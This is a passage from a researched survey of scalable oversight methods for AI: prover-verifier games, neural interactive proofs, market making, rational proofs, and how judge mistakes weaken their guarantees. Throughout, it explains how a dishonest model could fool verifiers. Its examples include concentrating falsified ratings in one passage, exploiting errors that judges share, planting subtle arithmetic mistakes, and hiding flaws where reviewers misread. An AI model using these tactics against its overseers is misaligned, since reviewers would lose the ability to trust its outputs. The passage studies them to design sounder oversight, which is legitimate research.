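The 2⁻⁴⁰ figure comes from the proof and bounds the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output of the computation. All the reported runs had honest provers, so nobody observed how often a cheating one succeeds. The computation treats the classifier's answers as true by definition. If the classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9 in most views, the correct output for "9" is "yes", and the protocol will confirm it. The experiment contained no such case among its correct digits, because the researchers kept only images for which the majority was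 right and ε was at least 1/8 with 256 views.

The test also didn't need a prover because, as Guan and colleagues point out, a verifier could estimate a simple majority by sampling about 76 views itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but the computation in this test does neither. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol can run with reasonable resources, but not that it helps with a task people would otherwise struggle to check.

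A second experiment measured the prover's speed on BLAKE3, an ordinary hash function with no oracle. The rewindable prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the prover in Flock, a leading proof system that uses hash trees. Part of the gain comes from a looser error bound, which is enough because a rewindable prover has only one attempt per run and the verifier sees it. A cheating Flock prover can retry in private until an attempt succeeds by chance, so Flock aims for 128 bits of security.

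### Which tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for tasks that involve human judgement. People make mistakes, so an output that would change if a few of their answers did doesn't mean much. Li and colleagues likewise advise being suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and is highly sensitive to each of them.

But many important tasks are sensitive in this way, including the ones that motivate this research. Chen and colleagues begin with the legal contract. Guan and colleagues begin with a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken, where one email may be enough to establish a violation. Requiring only 95% of a contract's passages to be acceptable would usually make the verdict robust, but then a contract with 50 bad passages could pass.

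Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. They leave a formal treatment to future work. The idea works well for a conclusion that rests on one question. If nine people all give the same answer, a model has to misreport at least five of them to reverse the verdict.

Spot-checking the ratings works badly for the contract. With nine raters per passage there are 9,000 ratings, and a model can hide a bad passage by misreporting five of that passage's ratings. The verifier would have to check about 1,800 ratings to reduce the soundness error to 1/3, and about 5,400 to reduce it to 1%. That is less work than collecting all 9,000, but one lawyer could judge the whole contract with 1,000 answers. Adding raters doesn't help, because the model still needs to falsify only about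 half the ratings for one passage, or 1 in 2,000 overall. Having several raters per passage protects against occasional mistakes spread over the whole contract, but not against a dishonest model that puts all its false answers in one passage.

Robustness is more plausible when a conclusion draws on many pieces of evidence and none of them is decisive, as in a literature review in which a clear majority of studies agree. If the review only counts the studies on each side, the verifier can sample them without a prover. The protocols are most useful for reviews that weigh the studies against each other or follow up some of them, but those reviews are also harder to make robust. For example, an early decision to exclude animal studies is only one answer among thousands, but it could change most of the later questions and reverse the conclusion.

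Li and colleagues show that the condition can be relaxed somewhat. ε-robustness corresponds to giving every answer the same weight in their measure of sensitivity, whereas their protocol can concentrate its checks on the answers that matter most. The model can also choose how to break down a claim as the debate goes on, while Chen and colleagues need a complete description of the computation in advance. But Li and colleagues' protocol is a debate, so it again depends on an opponent.

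## What do trained verifier models and market making guarantee?

In the protocols described so far, a designer writes the verifier's rules and then proves what they guarantee. Other researchers train the verifier, or train a model to predict what a person would conclude after hearing every argument. Their theorems describe an equilibrium of a game between models, so the guarantee depends on whether training reaches that equilibrium.

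### Learning to check

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a simple version with two neural networks. The prover receives a question and sends one message to the verifier, which uses the question and the message to answer yes or no. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, while the prover is trained to make the verifier answer yes, whether or not that is correct.

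The result depends on which network commits to a strategy first. If neither commits, they can get stuck in a Nash equilibrium where the prover sends noise and the verifier ignores it. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, because reading noise wouldn't help the verifier, and sending better messages wouldn't help the prover while the verifier ignores them.

Suppose the verifier commits to answering yes only if the message is a timetable without clashes. The prover's best response is to find one if it can, and if none exists, no message will get a yes. These strategies form a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. Anil and colleagues proved that if some deterministic verifier can achieve zero soundness and completeness error, the equilibria led by the verifier are exactly the error-free proof systems.

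Hammond and Adam-Day point out that this condition is restrictive, because only problems in NP have proofs with a soundness error of zero. The theorem therefore excludes the random checks that give interactive proofs their power. If the verifier can use randomness, the correspondence no longer holds. In their example with four possible inputs, a proof system with completeness error 0 and soundness error 5/8 is not an equilibrium, because the prover can get a false claim accepted more often by changing its message.

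The paper's example of the opposite failure, an equilibrium that is not a valid proof system, doesn't work as printed. The prover isn't playing its best response, because it could get one of the true claims accepted every time by sending a different message. But the worry is still justified, because the losses in this game are averages over inputs and can be low even when errors on rare inputs are large.

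### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. Their verifier reads a written solution to a maths problem and scores it from 0 to 1. A single prover model plays two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that score highly, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that score highly.

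They define the two properties for a verifier v and a family of provers 𝓗:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution is correct and v gives it a score of 1.
- **Soundness:** whenever any prover in 𝓗 gives an incorrect solution to any problem, v gives it a score of 0.

Restricting soundness to a family of provers resembles the step from proofs to arguments. The developer needs protection only against models of the size and type it consults.

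According to their theorem, a verifier and a helpful prover have both properties exactly when they belong to a Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. The theorem assumes that 𝓗 contains every function from problems to solutions, that each problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution, and that the verifier's loss is lowest only when its score matches the truth. The prover's reward must also depend first on whether the solution fits its role, and only then on the verifier's score. For example, a sneaky prover must earn more for a wrong solution with the lowest score than for a correct one with the highest.

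The proof uses the fact that neither prover can gain by switching solutions in an equilibrium. If some wrong solution had a score above 0, the sneaky prover would switch to it and the verifier would have a loss, so no such solution can exist in an equilibrium where the verifier has no loss. Similarly, a helpful prover that got a problem wrong would gain by switching to a correct solution.

But the proof assumes that the verifier's loss is zero in equilibrium. An unrestricted verifier can achieve this by classifying every solution correctly on its own, but then it hardly needs the game. A small verifier may not be able to. Suppose there is one problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the verifier can't distinguish them, so it has to give both the same score. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its best choice is 1/2. The game then has an equilibrium, but neither property holds.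 If the score is the probability of acceptance, the two errors add up to 1, which the verifier could also achieve by ignoring the prover.

The theorem therefore describes the ideal outcome of training and gives no bound for a verifier that falls short of it. Kirchner and colleagues say that real language models don't meet the theorem's assumptions and that there is no formal guarantee of finding the equilibrium efficiently.

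### What happened in training

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems with known answers. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier provers, then used reinforcement learning to train the prover in both roles against it. In the main runs, the verifier was pretrained with about a thousandth of the compute used for the prover.

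Early sneaky solutions were full of obvious mistakes, but later ones were subtler. In a problem from a late round, two people split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, using paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. The sneaky solution gives 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons instead of three and concludes that each person pays $100 instead of $75. Every other step is correct.

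To test the verifiers, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers against them with three different reward functions and counted the steps until an attack succeeded. Attacks generally took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three attacks for 8,000 steps from the second round on. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the attacks until the fifth round.

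Such a count is evidence that cheating has become harder, but it isn't a soundness error. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are far from complete and that there is no simple way to test a verifier against all sneaky provers in the family. The trained verifier also has no threshold for accepting a solution. It learned from comparisons between solutions. In two of the tests, an attack counted as successful when the sneaky prover was wrong at least 95% of the time and its wrong solutions scored as highly on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. A developer who wanted error rates would first have to choose a threshold.

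The relative size of the two models also mattered. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and training became unstable. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, possibly because the sneaky prover could easily predict its mistakes, although the researchers couldn't rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

The main aim was to make solutions easier for people to check. Seventy-five contractors made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to be correct became more accurate but wrote solutions that people struggled to judge. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate over the rounds and, by the end, were as easy to judge as the untrained model's, but it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness.

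People also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, but that finding comes from a ten-contractor pilot study that the researchers describe as flawed. If the finding holds up, training against a small verifier also produces a model that is better at deceiving people.

### Neural interactive proofs

In Kirchner and colleagues' game, the verifier can't ask anything. Hammond and Adam-Day let it exchange several messages with the prover and learn which questions to ask. In their protocol, called nip, both players' losses are built from the worst-case errors:

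- verifier's loss = completeness error + soundness error
- prover's loss = completeness error − soundness error

The verifier wants both errors to be small. The prover wants true claims accepted and false ones accepted too.

Their main theorem states that a prover and verifier form a valid proof system, with errors that sum to less than 1, if and only if they form an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. The proof sets the tolerance for "approximate" just wide enough to include every system whose errors sum to less than 1, so a system with a completeness error of 0.45 and a soundness error of 0.5 counts as an equilibrium even if much smaller errors are possible. Developers can use the theorem to choose which losses to minimise, but it gives them almost no information about how small the errors will be.

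Repetition may not shrink them either, because a neural network may misjudge the same input every time.

Training also has to minimise the verifier's worst-case error, which nobody can observe from a finite set of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day propose adding an adversary that searches for the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier does worst. To reach a Stackelberg equilibrium, they suggest updating the prover faster than the verifier, much as Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend for the estimator in their debate protocol. However, Hammond and Adam-Day's experiments mostly use simpler training methods.

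In the first experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs, each made of about ten points joined by lines, were the same apart from how their points were labelled. The researchers limited the verifier's network so that it could not reach full accuracy alone. With nip, verifiers learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. The other protocols, including debate, brought no improvement.

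The task suits nip because the verifier can pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other, which is hard to answer if the graphs differ. The verifier can't ask questions in the one-message game of Anil and colleagues, and Hammond and Adam-Day think this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that nip is generally better than debate.

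In the second experiment, which is closer to a real oversight problem, the models had to decide whether a Python program met a description in ordinary language. For each programming problem, GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into one of two human-written solutions, changing a median of seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini the verifier, and both went through eight rounds of fine-tuning.

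All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains in accuracy, around 11%, came from nip and from a variant with two provers that can't communicate during questioning. To approximate the worst case, the researchers ran each test problem ten times and counted the problems the verifier got wrong every time. Repetition can't correct these errors. Most protocols had considerably fewer of them than the verifier alone, and the two-prover variant had the fewest.

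This is a better measure than average accuracy, but it covers only the test problems and the provers that training produced, not a prover trained later to exploit this verifier.

Part of the completeness error came from the training method rather than the protocols. Each training round used only conversations in which the verifier had been right, and the debate judge and the lone verifier, which had started out rejecting too much, became even more reluctant to accept correct programs. When the researchers replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answer, this tendency largely disappeared, and every protocol had fewer problems that it always got wrong.

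### Grading proofs without an answer key

Both sets of experiments could use known numerical answers or test cases for programs to label solutions automatically. Mathematical proofs written in prose have neither, so Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier on proofs that experts had graded. The verifier describes the faults it finds and grades the proof 0, 0.5 or 1. Because it could give the right grade but report faults that don't exist, a second model checks whether the reported faults are real. The prover then trains on the verifier's grades. As the prover improves, the researchers combine many verification attempts to label harder proofs, then train the next verifier on them.

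The resulting model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This result is good evidence that the verifier's grades were useful for training, but it doesn't bound the probability that the verifier accepts a false proof, especially one written by a model trained to mislead it.

### When only the prover learns

An alternative in mathematics is a program such as Lean, which checks formal proofs by fixed rules. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum, 2024) also bases its guarantee on a fixed verifier. For its self-proving models, mentioned earlier, soundness holds for every question but completeness holds only on average. A designer constructs the verifier and proves its soundness before training begins, and training changes only the prover.

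In one of their examples, a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As proof, it supplies the equation 1·212 − 1·159 = 53 and the fact that 53 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides their difference, so it divides 53 and can't be larger. The verifier can check this with a little arithmetic, and its soundness error is 0 however the model was trained.

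With a fixed verifier, bad training can therefore harm only completeness, which a developer can estimate by testing the model on sample questions. A badly trained verifier may also accept false claims. But a fixed verifier is only an option when someone can write it, and nobody can write one that checks whether a lawyer would accept a clause.

### A market in beliefs

Market making needs no definition of a correct answer to get started. Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed it as an alternative to debate. It involves a human H and two models, a predictor M and an adversary Adv. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

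1. M states a probability that H will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
2. Adv sees this prediction and gives H an argument meant to move H's opinion as far as possible from it.
3. M makes a new prediction, taking the argument into account.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing. H's final opinion then serves as the target for all of M's predictions.

After training, the developer discards Adv and puts questions to M alone. M's prediction is like a market maker's price, and Adv is like a trader who profits from information the price doesn't yet reflect. If the prediction is stable, Adv can't find an argument that would shift it. In the ideal case, M therefore predicts what H would believe after hearing every relevant argument.

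Adv has to be myopic, meaning it cares only about its reward for the current step. Suppose the price is 0.5 and an honest argument would move it to 0.9. A myopic Adv makes the argument and earns 0.4. An Adv that plans ahead could first mislead H, pushing the price down to 0.1, and then reveal the truth, earning 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 in total. It could also withhold information at the end of the procedure. Hubinger proposes using transparency tools and M itself to check for such planning, but offers no proof that the checks would work.

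### How powerful is the market?

A commenter on the post objected that H can only use arguments that H can check. Suppose 600 of 1,000 coins show heads. H can look at only one coin at a time, and estimates the number of heads by counting each unseen coin as half a head. If Adv can reveal only 20 coins, H's final estimate can't exceed 510, so an M that predicts H perfectly will never output 600. The commenter compared market making to NP and debate to the larger class PSPACE.

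Hubinger replied that H can do much more if Adv may cite M's own predictions. To add up a long list, H accepts only arguments of the form "M predicts x for the first half and y for the second half, so the total is x + y". For a list with one number, H looks at the number. If M is right about all shorter lists, Adv can profit by correcting a wrong total for the whole list. By induction, a market that Adv can't exploit must give the right total.

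*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a later post by Hubinger from the same year, extends the argument to every problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time. If the texts may contain pointers to other texts too long for H to read, market making can handle any problem a computer can solve at all. A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, showed that another proposal, in which a model imitates a person who can consult that same model, can also handle every problem in EXP.

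These results show that a model with exactly the lowest possible loss will answer correctly, but not that H could recognise a wrong answer from a model with a higher loss, so they don't make market making safer than debate. Adding 1,024 numbers by halving involves 2,047 questions to M. If M answers each one correctly with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, the chance that every answer is correct is only about 13%.

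M's mistakes can also support each other. The commenter's example is a model that believes 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. Adv can't profit by using one belief to correct the other. Hubinger's proof avoids such circles because each list depends only on shorter lists, but most questions outside mathematics have no obvious order like this.

The price will never stabilize if Adv can always say something to change H's mind, whatever answer H gives. Hubinger expected that a misleading argument would earn nothing in the long run if another argument could undo its effect. But Hubinger also accepted that false arguments might convince H more than true ones, even after H had heard all the counterarguments.

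### From a price to an error rate

M outputs a price, such as 0.8, rather than accepting or rejecting a claim. To define soundness and completeness errors, we therefore have to choose a threshold τ, accept a claim if M's price is at least τ, and say which claims are true. A perfect M is correct by definition if "true" means "H would believe it after hearing everything", even where H would be fooled. It can be wrong if "true" means something independent of H.

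The soundness error would be the highest probability, over all false claims and all the adversaries allowed in training, that the final M gives a price of τ or more. The verifier in an interactive proof checks each new claim as it arrives, whereas in market making the checking happens during training and users have to trust M afterwards.

Hubinger's complexity theorems concern formally defined problems, so it is clear which claims are true, and both errors are zero if M is exactly optimal. The theorems give no bound for an M that is only nearly optimal, or for an M trained against an adversary that holds arguments back. No published theorem appears to supply these bounds.

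Good calibration wouldn't fill that gap either. A forecaster is calibrated if its prices match how often the claims are true, so that 90% of the claims it prices at 0.9 are true. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and M can't distinguish them from the false ones, so it prices all 1,000 at 0.9. M is perfectly calibrated, but with an acceptance threshold of 0.9 it accepts all 100 false ones.

Calibration does give a bound on average if one also knows how many claims are false. Among accepted claims, at most a fraction 1 − τ are false, and it follows that

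share of false claims accepted ≤ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (true claims/false claims)

With τ = 0.9 and equal numbers of true and false claims, M accepts at most one in nine of the false ones. With nine true claims for every false one, the bound rises to 1, so M could accept every false claim. The bound also holds only for the mix of claims on which M is calibrated, so it gives little protection if an opponent chooses which claims M sees.

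In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried market making with existing language models, without training them. One copy of a model gave an answer and a probability, and another copy argued to change that probability as much as possible. They stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities lay within 0.2 of each other. The 0.2 limit is only a stopping rule, not a threshold for accepting claims.

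They compared each model's final accuracy with the accuracy of its first answer on five sets of factual and ethical questions. Qwen models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set. GPT and Llama models gained less, and on one set they lost about a point. Changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 3.5 points to a gain of 20.

Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so these results don't show whether the models accepted fewer false claims or rejected fewer true ones. Some of the gain may come from giving the model more chances to think, since the baseline is a single first answer. The same model also acted as both predictor and judge, whereas Hubinger's M predicts someone else's opinion. Gho and colleagues say they assumed good faith on both sides and didn't explore how well the method works with deceptive models.

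### Paying for the truth

A method related to market making does have theorems to support it. *Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) replaces the honest and cheating provers of the usual theory with a prover that tries to maximize its earnings. The verifier chooses a payment rule instead of trying to catch lies. Under this rule, the prover earns the most, on average, only if the verifier learns the correct answer.

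The contract with 1,000 passages shows how this works. The model reports the share q of passages that the lawyer would accept. The verifier picks one passage at random and asks her about it. It pays 1 − (1 − q)² if she accepts the passage and 1 − q² if she rejects it. If the true share is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The model can influence only the last term, so its best report is q = p, and any other report makes its expected score worse by (q − p)². This is a proper scoring rule, which is also used to reward weather forecasters for stating their real probabilities.

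The lawyer answers one question here, whereas an interactive proof with both errors at 1/3 would need at least 334 questions. The two results are consistent because the payment rule doesn't protect against a prover willing to lose money. Instead of a soundness error, the rule has a payment gap, which is the amount a prover loses on average by lying. The table shows this gap as a share of the maximum payment for three examples from earlier sections.

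| Question | True count | False report | Payment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more than 500 of 1,000 studies support the claim? | 300 | 501 | 0.04 |
| Are all 1,000 passages acceptable? | 999 | 1,000 | 0.000001 |
| Is the number of yes answers to 2⁴⁰ questions odd? | Any | Off by one | about 10⁻²⁴ |

Chang and colleagues used the problem in the last row to show that interactive proofs can't check every computation that consults an oracle. A perfectly rational prover would solve this problem for a verifier that asks a single question. Azar and Micali proved that one message is enough for counting problems of this type in general. But a model with any other motive, however weak, might ignore a loss of 10⁻²⁴.

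Small gaps are also a problem for training, because a model learns from the payoffs it receives, not from their expected value. If the true and false reports on the contract were compared on the same randomly chosen passages, the lawyer would have to give about 4,000 answers before the expected difference in payoff equaled one standard error. She could read the whole contract with a quarter of that effort. Prover-estimator debate has a similar weakness, since its guarantees are also differences in payoff.

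Azar and Micali's theorems about rational proofs don't carry over to market making, even though M's loss is also a scoring rule. A rational proof scores the prover against an answer that the verifier obtains independently, while market making scores M against H's final opinion, which Adv has been trying to influence.

One can still measure a payment gap in practice. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) compares what a model earns by arguing for the true answer with what it earns by arguing for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 in the first case and the false answer 0.6 in the second, the difference in log scores is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29.

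Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues illustrate why the payment gap matters with a judge who believes whatever the model says. Such a judge would be right most of the time, since current models usually tell the truth, but the payment gap would be zero because a lie would always succeed too. They list market making among the proposals for overseeing capable models, but they tested only debate and some simpler protocols, using models that they had instructed to argue for a given answer.

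## What happens to the guarantees when the judge makes mistakes?

Most of the theorems so far assume that the judge always answers correctly. Even a small error rate can greatly weaken the guarantees. In the earlier example of the protocol by Li and colleagues, the judge holds 293 debates, each ending with a single human judgement, and rejects the claim if Alice loses even one. If each judgement independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, an honest Alice loses at least one debate with probability 1 − 0.99²⁹³, which raises the completeness error from 0 to about 95%.

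The remedy depends on what causes the errors. Some are slips, where a judge misreads a line that someone else, or the same person on another day, would probably read correctly. Others are shared errors, which every judge makes on the same question, perhaps because they all learned the same wrong rule. A model can also cause errors by how it presents its material.

Repeating judgements works well against slips. If five judges decide the last question of each debate by majority vote, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 votes, and the completeness error falls from 95% to 0.3%. This requires 1,465 judgements instead of 293.

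Extra judges don't help with errors that all the judges share. Five people who misjudge the same 1% of questions will be wrong as often as one of them. If a dishonest Alice knows which questions these are, she can make her false claim depend only on them. The judges will then side with her every time, so the soundness error is 1.

When errors are induced, repeating the judgment can make a wrong verdict more likely. Suppose a judge misjudges a plainly written argument 10% of the time and a cleverly misleading version of it 60% of the time. A majority vote of nine such judges is wrong less than once in 1,000 votes on the plain version, but 73% of the time on the misleading one. With 25 judges, the error rate on the misleading version rises to 85%.

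Debate can make a judge err more or less often. In one experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% after a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The drop may be due to chance (p = 0.068).

Such errors can appear even when a model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation concentrates a model's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, because training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the others.

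### How independent are the judges?

Developers often use several AI models as judges, hoping they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers, all released in 2024 or 2025. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

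If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of k judges is worth about as much as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. Kohli measured a φ of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes. However many similar judges one adds, the total can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72% of the pairs, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with an expected 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

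Many of these sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the "errors" were reasonable readings that most people did not share. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between four and six. The comparison between judges and people is rough, because the same people's answers determined what counted as correct.

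### What a random oracle covers

The debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues models human judgment as a random oracle, whose answers are independent draws. This accounts for slips and honest disagreement, because enough answers can be used to estimate how likely people are to say yes.

The protocol doesn't protect against errors that raters share. It takes the probability of a yes as given, so if 90% of raters hold the same misconception, it will reproduce that misconception. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works if the oracle is wrong on a limited set of questions, or on a random set.

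Robust computations offer some protection. In the earlier example with 1,000 studies, the model had to misreport at least 201 of them, and the chance that 21 random checks missed them all was below 1%. Suppose the checking panel would wrongly approve 150 of the unsupportive studies. The model can count those in its favour without risk and needs only 51 other false entries. The chance that 21 checks miss all 51 is 33%.

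Here, increasing the number of checks to 88 brings the probability back below 1%. But if the panel would wrongly approve 201 studies or more, the model can limit its false entries to those studies, and no number of checks will expose it.

### A reviewer who slips

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, build the reviewer's errors into the protocol. A person reviews a single claim by a language model. In each round the person asks for some detail, the model supplies it, and the person checks it. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if time runs out. The theorems use three numbers, which may differ from round to round:

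- **The false-pass bound q:** if the claim is false and the person carries out the check correctly, the claim passes with probability at most q, whatever the model answers.
- **The execution bound c:** the person carries out the check correctly with probability at least c.
- **The response bound a:** if the claim is true, an honest model gives an adequate answer with probability at least a.

A false claim is sure to fail if the person carries out the check correctly and the check exposes the falsehood. This happens with probability at least c(1 − q), so a false claim passes with probability at most

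1 − c(1 − q)

In Freivalds' check of a matrix product, q is 1/2. If the person does 90% of the checks correctly, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. This bound covers the worst case, in which every check done incorrectly ends in a pass.

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by 1 − c(1 − q) after each passed check. They accept the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest soundness error they will tolerate. For δ = 0.05, the threshold is 20. In the example, five passes bring the score to 19.9 and six bring it to 36, so the person needs six checks, while someone who never made mistakes would need five.

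Zhang and colleagues prove that a false claim's score has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. At each step, the score is multiplied by 1/0.55 with probability at most 0.55 and otherwise drops to zero, so on average it doesn't grow. Similarly, a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets better than fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long they play, because otherwise they would have more than $1 on average.

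The reviewer can therefore choose each question based on earlier answers and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee. With an ordinary significance test, by contrast, a researcher who checks the data repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result will get too many false positives. The rounds also don't have to be independent, as long as q and c hold in each round whatever happened before.

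The score isn't the probability that the claim is true. If only one in 1,000 claims is true, a reviewer who accepts 5% of the false ones will accept about 50 false claims for every true one.

### The shortest and the longest review

A true claim passes a round if the model answers adequately, which has probability a, and the person carries out the check correctly, which has probability c. So the reviewer accepts a true claim after n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. If the model always answers adequately and c = 0.9, this bound is 0.53 after six checks. The reviewer would then accept a wrong matrix product at most 3% of the time, but could reject a correct one up to 47% of the time.

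Each additional check lowers both the upper bound on the probability of accepting a false claim and the lower bound on the probability of accepting a true one, so the soundness target sets a minimum number of checks and the completeness target sets a maximum. In one of the paper's examples, q is 0.2, and c starts at 0.985 and falls by 0.001 with each check as the reviewer tires. If the soundness error may be at most 10% and the completeness error at most 20%, any number of checks from 2 to 11 meets both targets. With Freivalds' check and c = 0.9, keeping the soundness error to at most 5% requires at least six checks, but keeping the completeness error to at most 20% allows no more than two, so no number of checks meets both targets.

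This conflict arises partly because one failed check ends the review. Suppose the reviewer instead runs 20 of Freivalds' checks and accepts if at least 16 pass. With the same bounds, the soundness error is at most 1.9% and the completeness error at most 4.3%. Tolerating some failures works here because, on average, true claims pass at least 90% of checks and false ones pass at most 55%.

### Checking a conference schedule

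A more lenient rule doesn't always help. In Zhang and colleagues' main example, a model produces a conference schedule with ten sessions and a claim that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists 100 requirements. Ten of these, one per session, are that the speakers and room are available at that time. The other 90 cover the 45 pairs of sessions, with one requirement about shared speakers and one about shared rooms for each pair. In each round, the organizer picks a requirement at random and checks the schedule against the records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the organizer finds the conflict when the requirement about shared speakers for that pair is drawn.

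A schedule with one conflict passes a correct check with probability 0.99. With c = 0.9, the bound is 1 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.991, so each passed check raises the score by less than 1%. For δ = 0.05, the organizer needs 332 passed checks. The guaranteed probability that a correct schedule passes all 332 is 0.9³³², which is less than one in a quadrillion.

If the organizer has time for only 20 checks, the score can't rise above 1.2. The organizer then rejects every schedule, which gives a soundness error of 0 and a completeness error of 1.

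The organizer's mistakes make little difference to soundness, since the review would need 299 checks even without them. But they destroy the guarantee that correct schedules will be accepted. To keep the completeness error below 20% over some 300 checks, the organizer could get no more than about one check in 1,300 wrong.

Tolerating some failures wouldn't help either. The bounds allow a correct schedule to pass only 90% of checks and a faulty one to pass 99.1%, so counting passes can't tell them apart. A counting rule can work only if ac is greater than 1 − c(1 − q). Roughly, the reviewer has to make mistakes less often than a check exposes a flaw. With 100 requirements and a model that always answers adequately, c must be above 0.99.

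The bounds are pessimistic because c doesn't distinguish missed conflicts from false alarms. If the organizer always ticks the box when distracted, a correct schedule never fails, and the review with 332 checks works. But correct schedules will almost never pass if the organizer always sees a conflict when distracted.

For a list this short, the organizer would do better to check all of it. Suppose slips are independent, and the organizer compares the entries for each requirement nine times and goes with the majority, which takes 900 comparisons. The organizer then misses a conflict less than once in 1,000 reviews and rejects a correct schedule at most 8.5% of the time. But an organizer who misreads the time format will make the same mistake in all nine comparisons.

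Real reviewers also want to follow up on suspicious answers. The theorem allows this if the reviewer uses a fixed share of rounds to check random requirements and the model can't tell which rounds these are. The follow-up questions may uncover conflicts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they add any evidence. If only a fifth of the questions are random, the required number of passed checks rises from 332 to 1,663.

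### Five easy checks or one hard one

Splitting up a review can also make it more reliable, because people make fewer mistakes on small tasks. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways of checking the product of two 20 by 20 matrices. The reviewer either multiplies the matrices directly or spends the same total effort running several of Freivalds' checks. Direct multiplication exposes every wrong product if done correctly, so its q is 0. The targets are to accept a wrong product at most 5% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time.

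| Review | Bound on accepting a wrong product | Bound on accepting a correct product | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct multiplication | 0.062 | 0.938 | No |
| Four of Freivalds' checks | 0.065 | 0.929 | No |
| Five of Freivalds' checks | 0.033 | 0.911 | Yes |
| Six of Freivalds' checks | 0.017 | 0.866 | No |

Direct multiplication fails because the verdict depends on one long task, which the reviewer completes correctly with probability 0.938. A mistake in the multiplication might lead the reviewer to accept a wrong product, so the soundness error could be as high as 0.062. With five smaller checks, a wrong product is accepted only if it passes all five. Six checks are too many because each gets less of the reviewer's effort and a correct product has one more chance to be rejected.

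The result depends on numbers that Zhang and colleagues made up for illustration. In their model, c falls exponentially with the "cognitive load" of a check. They assign direct multiplication a load of 0.20 and the five smaller checks a combined load of 0.06. But the smaller checks take 11,700 arithmetic operations, and direct multiplication takes 15,600. If the load fell only in proportion to the number of operations, the bound on accepting a correct product would be about 0.887, and the five checks would miss their target too. If direct multiplication had a load of 0.10 instead of 0.20, it would meet both targets by itself.

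Nobody has measured these loads, or the value of c for real reviewers. The paper's simulations use language models in both roles, so they don't provide either measurement.

### When the model makes checking harder

The execution bound has to hold for every question, after every possible conversation and against every model. If a reviewer always misreads a certain kind of entry, c is 0 for that entry, and the theorem does not protect against a model that hides a conflict there.

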